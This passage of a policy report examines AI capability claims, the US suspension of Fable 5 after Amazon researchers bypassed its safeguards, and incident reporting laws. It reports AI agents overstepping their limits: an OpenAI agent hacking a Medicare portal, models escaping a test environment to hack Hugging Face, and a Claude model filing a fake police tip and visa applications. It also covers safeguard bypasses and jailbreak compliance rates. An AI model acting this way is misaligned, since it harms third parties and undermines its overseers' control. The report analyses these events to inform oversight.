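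On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several well-known tests. Many news reports said R1 had cost less than $6 million and compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. But that figure covered only a single training run of V3, while the American figures were entire budgets. DeepSeek said in *Nature* that September that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

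On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and said cheaper methods would be welcome. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off most AI trade and research with China.

Some people said DeepSeek's success showed that export controls on chips had failed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that training costs were falling for everyone, that DeepSeek was roughly on the expected trend, and that the controls therefore mattered more than ever. He was defending a policy that holds back one of his competitors, but he was right that it was wrong to compare DeepSeek's training cost with other companies' whole budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, said without offering public proof that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced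 chips that it couldn't legally have bought.

No one has shown that DeepSeek's figure was false, and the company stated the figure's main limitation from the start. Most of the misleading reports were other people's summaries of it, and these appear to be honest mistakes.

### What CAISI measured

CAISI, the US testing agency, published its own evaluation eight months after R1 appeared. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the agency compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. The security gap was larger. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

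CAISI also found that one of the American models could do similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model. That figure compares the cost of using the models, so it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek trained V3 for $5.6 million. Readers who remembered only that DeepSeek was cheap could easily think CAISI had disproved the company's claim.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results support his warning about security better than his remark about ability. Eric Hartford, who publishes modified versions of open models, called the evaluation political and said it offered no evidence of backdoors or spyware. CAISI has a stake in the outcome, since NIST describes it as part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed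 a security risk by new US government report* notes that the agency called Chinese models "adversary AI".

CAISI's interest in the result doesn't make its numbers wrong, but some of them are hard to interpret. For example, it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell whether that means 40% against 10% or 4% against 1%.

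The evaluation came too late to cause the first restrictions on DeepSeek. Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices in February 2025 because of concerns about data security.

### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous. It said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a technical post, Anthropic explained that it couldn't responsibly describe over 99% of the flaws because they had not yet been fixed. This was a good reason to withhold the details, but it meant governments had to take the claim of thousands of flaws largely on trust.

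*That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says governments wanted the claims about Mythos Preview checked independently. UK AISI had early access to the model and had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with older systems. It published its results within about a week.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

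In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison concluded that AISI had backed up Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities. AISI's results do support those claims, but only indirectly, because AISI tested attacks on systems built to be vulnerable, while Anthropic's most striking claim was about flaws in software that experts had examined for years. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and AISI said it couldn't be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

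*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that Anthropic had claimed together. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so companies were also searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it outperformed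 earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities aren't just "hype", though its advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

### From the announcement to the June order

Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It called this Project Glasswing, and soon added about 40 more companies in consultation with security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement caused panic among foreign governments and businesses, who wanted access too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American response, largely because officials feared attacks on the financial system.

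The administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China. This damaged trust with the security agencies before the June dispute began.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed an order on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls it a scaled-back version, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) both describe it as nearly identical to the earlier draft. If they are right, the objection delayed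 the order by 12 days and changed it very little.

In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

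Neither Mythos nor Anthropic appears in the order, but its trusted partners and coordinated repairs closely resemble Project Glasswing, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company had worked with officials on the approach since about late April. Mythos almost certainly influenced the order. It is harder to know what the government would have done without Anthropic's public claims, because AISI's results would probably have alarmed officials anyway, and other models were also improving quickly. In a later post, AISI noted that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded its earlier trend, in which the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months.

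### Warning or self-interest

Anthropic presented its announcement as a warning that defenders needed time to prepare. AISI's results and Epoch's analysis support the warning's main factual claim, that the model was much better at attacks than its predecessors.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that its warnings were intended to frighten officials into adopting rules that would suit Anthropic and burden its competitors. He said this six months before Mythos Preview, so it was not an assessment of that model. Albergotti (2025) rejected the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that the company's leaders meant what they said. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira thought that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried, but that the company benefited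 from treating the danger as manageable while it went on building AI.

Anthropic did have something to gain. It had investors to impress before a planned share sale, and Project Glasswing introduced its model to dozens of large customers. But if Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back competitors, it got very little from the June order, because the order is voluntary and applies to any developer whose model passes the same threshold.

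Ten days after the order, the government shut down Anthropic's new models and left its competitors' alone. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic's claims may therefore have made the government quicker to act against it. This makes the explanation that Anthropic raised alarm simply for profit less convincing, but it doesn't prove that the claims were sincere, since a company can misjudge the effects of its own publicity.

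### The suspension of Fable 5

In June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
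| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells Bessent that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | A Commerce Department letter imposing export controls arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic has taken both models offline for everyone |
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington, without agreement |
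| 26 June | The department allows a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Access returns |

The account of the 90-minute ultimatum comes from a source at Anthropic. Officials told reporters they had already spent hours that day asking the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. The letter barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

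Amazon's report certainly reached the people who decided and was probably the immediate trigger, but some officials already wanted to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. At least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays a claim that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the bypass, although the officials' evidence is unclear. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with it.

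The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether national security was the real reason for the order. That suspicion is understandable but unproven. Officials who disliked the company could still have been worried about the model.

### What each side said about the bypass

An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask cloud companies about security risks and that Amazon doesn't share details of those conversations. It is unclear who started the conversation in this case. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. In Herrera and Nolan's account, chief executive Andy Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else, and also said he was worried about the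 hacking abilities of all the leading models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic accepted that the researchers had obtained the outputs in their report, which were several software vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them. It disputed that these outputs were dangerous. On the evening of the suspension, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

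That is one party's account of tests it ran itself, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read a copy of the report she got from Anthropic, thought the government had overreacted and the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of practitioners said other commercial and open models could reproduce the results.

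The Commerce Department's letter gave no technical details. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted all foreign nationals. The department didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

In July the head of the department's export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. He also confirmed that no other department had conducted a review, which he said the law didn't require.

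His answer doesn't explain the timing. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and, according to the source close to Anthropic, hadn't objected to the release. Officials may have changed their assessment in the day after Jassy's call, or had concerns earlier and not told the company. They haven't published the evaluation, so outsiders can't tell which.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have given a public account. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had considered inadequate on 12 June. Both views could be compatible, because officials might think that even strong safeguards are not enough for a model with unusual hacking skills.

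### How a true finding can mislead about danger

No one seems to dispute that Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard. But there was no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is, so "researchers bypassed the safeguards" could describe anything from a trivial bypass to a serious one.

Suppose free models can already do 50 of 100 hacking tasks. One bypass of a stronger model's safeguards unlocks 5 of those 50, so an attacker gains nothing new. Another bypass unlocks 40 tasks, including 20 that no free model can do. The discoverer of either bypass could truthfully tell a minister that it produced information usable in a cyberattack.

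A reassuring statement can mislead in the same way. If weaker models can produce everything in a report, its outputs weren't especially dangerous, but the researchers may have stopped after a few easy tasks when the technique might have worked on hard ones too. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. To check this, someone outside the company would have to try it on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do.

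With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has started drafting a severity scale with four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

A scale like this would have helped officials ask better questions on 11 June. One weakness is that its first criterion compares a bypass with what other tools can do at the time. If free models get better at hacking, the same bypass will score lower each year, even though the attacks it helps with are just as harmful. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would grade, so a government might want to decide for itself how to weight the criteria.

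Anthropic says the new safeguard blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. That figure covers a known attack, not new ones. The safeguard also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests.

### Speed, correction and cost

The quickest decision, on Amazon's report, had the least public evidence. Officials took about a day to act and reversed the decision 18 days later. Eight weeks passed between the Mythos Preview announcement and the June order, and AISI published an independent test in the first week.

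The reversal doesn't prove that the suspension was a mistake. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", and he judged that appropriate safeguards were in place. He could reasonably say that the controls had forced an improvement, though Anthropic could describe the same events as fixing a minor problem to get its product back.

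A short pause while CAISI examined the report would have been much less disruptive than a worldwide shutdown, and both sides had a chance to arrange one. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and it refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. But according to the company, officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat, which is a poor basis for asking a company to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

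Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the dispute. Foreign partners lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access to the model they worked on. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control expert at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" because it covered allies as well as adversaries. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, leaving the model online could have done much more harm. The government could at least undo its decision in under three weeks, whereas the missiles the United States built during the supposed missile gap remained after the estimates changed.

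Misreadings of DeepSeek's training cost were harder to correct, although the company had published the necessary qualification before anyone misread the figure. Investors and politicians reacted before analysts explained it, and the government's own evaluation did not address the training cost.

The suspension may also affect what companies tell governments. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the June order. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners at the government's request. Some developers will probably share more with officials before a launch to avoid surprises later. Others may become more careful about which outside researchers they let test their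 models, since a single report led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

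## AI safety reports: omissions, delays and reporting laws

In June 2026, the American government acted on Amazon's report about Fable 5 within about a day. A week later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government for almost 12 weeks.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model that lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

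| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

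The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California when it happened.

OpenAI found the breach up to 54 days after it happened, while reviewing old test and training runs, then waited at least 29 days before writing to the agency. The agency took the portal offline less than six days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded as quickly, the portal would have gone offline around 17 August, four weeks sooner. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those weeks.

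OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. He added that the company had reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI was slow to report the breach but not dishonest about it.

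The email's wording and destination may also have slowed the response. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs. After confirming the flaw, the agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. Soon afterwards the prime minister raised the incident at the UN General Assembly, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The government then set up a task force and began considering compulsory reporting of such incidents. Officials had at first treated the breach as a website flaw, and only later as an attack on a government by an AI agent.

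The accounts also differ on whether the agent reached credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of this, but Dinheiro Vivo says that the agent viewed some. OpenAI may have learned more after writing, or the two accounts may refer to different kinds of credentials. The discrepancy is a reason to require companies to correct their first reports, but it doesn't establish misreporting.

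### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

Three days after Kwon's apology, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had acted on outside websites in ways it hadn't intended. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide. This happened during a test involving randomly chosen websites. Lianhe Zaobao's *白宫指Anthropic模型到政府网站耍诈 强制AI业者通报补救安全事故* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to open accounts or submit anything destructive, but hadn't specifically told it not to submit forms. Anthropic said the model seemed to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

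The model sent the tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and a spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The police criticised the delay.

A test model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website, and the department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real one. Anthropic told the department on 8 October 2026. A department official dated 19 of the applications to August and one to May. Only PJ Media places the August applications in 2025, which would make the delay in reporting them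 about 14 months instead of two.

At the Sydney hearing on 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected such activity. By then Anthropic had known about the police tip for eight days, and it told the police the next day. Police following a false lead could waste a lot of work in nine days, even if that is arguably "a matter of days".

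Most of the delay in this case, as in Australia, came before the company knew what its model had done. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins, and a wider search later found a fourth, from January. Anthropic's first count was too low, apparently through honest error. A count of incidents, like a capability score, is a minimum that depends on how hard someone looked. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet during these break-ins, so the company can't rely on the model to report such break-ins.

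Anthropic wrote that its newly disclosed cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. The damage was probably minimal, as Anthropic wrote, but "fraudulent" suggests an intent to deceive that nobody has shown.

### A requirement without stated penalties

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called this process "not optional" and a national security obligation. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, the task force also warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate remedies. But Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement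 gave no penalties or means of enforcement.

Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about a material fact. That would cover a company that falsely denied an incident when asked, but it doesn't generally require a company to report one unasked.

The force held its first formal meeting the following week and began work on a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices are voluntary (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, 2026, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*), although the White House had called reporting compulsory a week before.

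The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromises the controls its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into the action. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit this definition. The police tip is less clear, because the model's instructions didn't specifically forbid submitting forms. The practices also encourage companies to share near-misses, which could alert officials to a safeguard that often nearly fails, before it fails badly.

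Officials were still working on reporting standards in mid-November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December, Trump's AI task force met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they set dates for internal controls, including monitoring to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. Penalties may eventually come from the Justice Department, which has set up a separate task force to develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

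### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek's V3 needed.

These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. *Catastrophic risk* means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must separately report any "critical safety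 incident".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began as a tougher bill, but the state revised it to follow California's law more closely. It still sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and higher fines for repeated violations than California's law does.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

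| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| What can bring a fine for misleading officials | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | False statements | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
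| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the earlier condition for when lying pays, California's maximum fine alone would deter a false report worth $50 million to a company only if the state caught at least 98% of such reports. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, which would deter a false report worth €50 million even if the chance of detection were only about 8%. But the Commission can impose less than the maximum, and a company that expects a much smaller fine will be harder to deter.

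Like SB 53, American consumer law can punish misleading claims about safety. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Those claims concern what OpenAI told customers, not governments, and courts have yet to decide them. The same month, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion under consumer law for deceptive statements about privacy and other matters. Meta said it would appeal.

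### When a wrong statement breaks the law

SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If the invented company's score of 12 was relevant to catastrophic risk, the exception wouldn't cover a falsified score or a lower score that the company picked so that the model would look harmless. It should cover an honest error.

Weak testing is the hardest case to judge. A team might sincerely believe that one attempt per exercise is enough, but a court could still find that belief unreasonable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. California's law can therefore cover some careless statements as well as deliberate or reckless ones. The EU's law also covers negligence.

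Both laws leave room for omissions. California asks companies for summaries, which they write themselves. They can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, although they must justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The EU's fines for misleading information depend on what the Commission asks, so a company may give an accurate but unhelpful answer to a vague question.

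### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that the company hadn't put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

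OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work by itself for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

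The dispute is partly about the model's capability. OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own staff. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI underestimated the new model's autonomy, it would have left out safeguards required even under its own reading of its framework.

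SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, since OpenAI explained its reading publicly at the time of the release. But the law also penalises large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, and the exception doesn't cover that. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have broken the law without making a dishonest statement. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the passage before the release, which the law allows if the company publishes the change and its reasons.

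Only California's attorney general can bring a case under this part of the law. In February a representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The misreporting alleged in the complaint is therefore unproven. Companies write their own frameworks, so a lenient reading by the attorney general would encourage them to write vague ones, while a strict reading might encourage them to promise less.

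### Why the Hugging Face breach escaped the law

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed its models' role anyway.

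The text of SB 53, as signed, helps to explain why. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

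A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage doesn't fit the first three. The fourth comes closest, and lawyers could argue over whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much the risk rose. But a company acting in good faith could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report the break-in.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Such incidents would include conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would probably cover the Medicare breach, since the agent used hacking to reach non-public data, but probably not the visa forms or the police tip, because the models used forms open to anyone.

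OpenAI's proposal was narrower than the federal definition of a control incident. It came late in California's legislative session, 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks. OpenAI had opposed an earlier California bill and didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. OpenAI identified a real gap, but this history is a reason to read its wording carefully.

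Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The same model behavior could therefore be reportable in one case and not in another, depending on whether it caused such harm.

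Under SB 53, incident reports also go to a state office rather than to the victim. Even if the law had covered the Medicare breach, Australia wouldn't have learned that it needed to close its portal from a confidential report to California alone.

### Penalties and the cost of bad news

A candid incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as they help anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

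Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into a hospital's computers. Reporting this will bring lawsuits and delays that cost the developer C. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it will pay C anyway, plus a fine F. With a probability p of discovery, silence costs p(C + F) on average. Reporting is therefore at least as cheap when

p ≥ C / (C + F).

| Cost of reporting (C) | Fine for silence (F) | Chance of discovery needed |
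|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 95% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 67% |
| $20 million | $100 million | 17% |
| $2 million | $100 million | 2% |

A larger fine helps most in this example, but a lower cost of reporting also helps, and the two work best together. Raising the fine for silence makes honesty more attractive, but raising liability for what the report reveals discourages it.

The calculation assumes that the developer already knows about the break-in. A developer that never searches its records has nothing to report, and California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. Searching is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A company that expects each discovery to bring a lawsuit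 may search less carefully. Larger fines for failing to report known incidents would give it more reason to do so, unless the law also required companies to search, as OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would for models in training.

Outsiders sometimes find what a company has missed or kept quiet. CNA reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them. But the Medicare breach might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not described the flaw, which the agency then had to confirm.

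### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects people from some legal consequences if they meet set conditions. American aviation has used one since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Regulators give up some punishments in return for information about mistakes they would otherwise rarely hear about.

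In November 2026, a White House task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as being for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI attacks. On that account, the policy would encourage a company like Hugging Face to report an attack on itself, but would not encourage a company like OpenAI to report what its agents had done. The two accounts may each describe part of a broader policy.

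A safe harbour for AI developers would be most useful if it protected the report but not the conduct behind it. For example, after a break-in to a hospital's systems, a law could stop prosecutors from using a promptly filed incident report as evidence of negligence, but still let the hospital sue using evidence from its own systems. The protection could end if the developer reported late, left out facts it knew or failed to correct an error. Some developers would still hesitate to report bad news because it could harm them, but a broader immunity would leave victims to bear the losses from developers' experiments.

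SB 53 gives those who report incidents more limited protection. It exempts their reports from California's public records law, so competitors and journalists can't get them through a records request. The state must instead publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Confidentiality makes an honest report less commercially damaging, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a misleading one.

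### Employees who speak up

Someone inside the company may know that a report is misleading long before the government does. Whistleblowers can supply the test logs and internal messages that outsiders lack.

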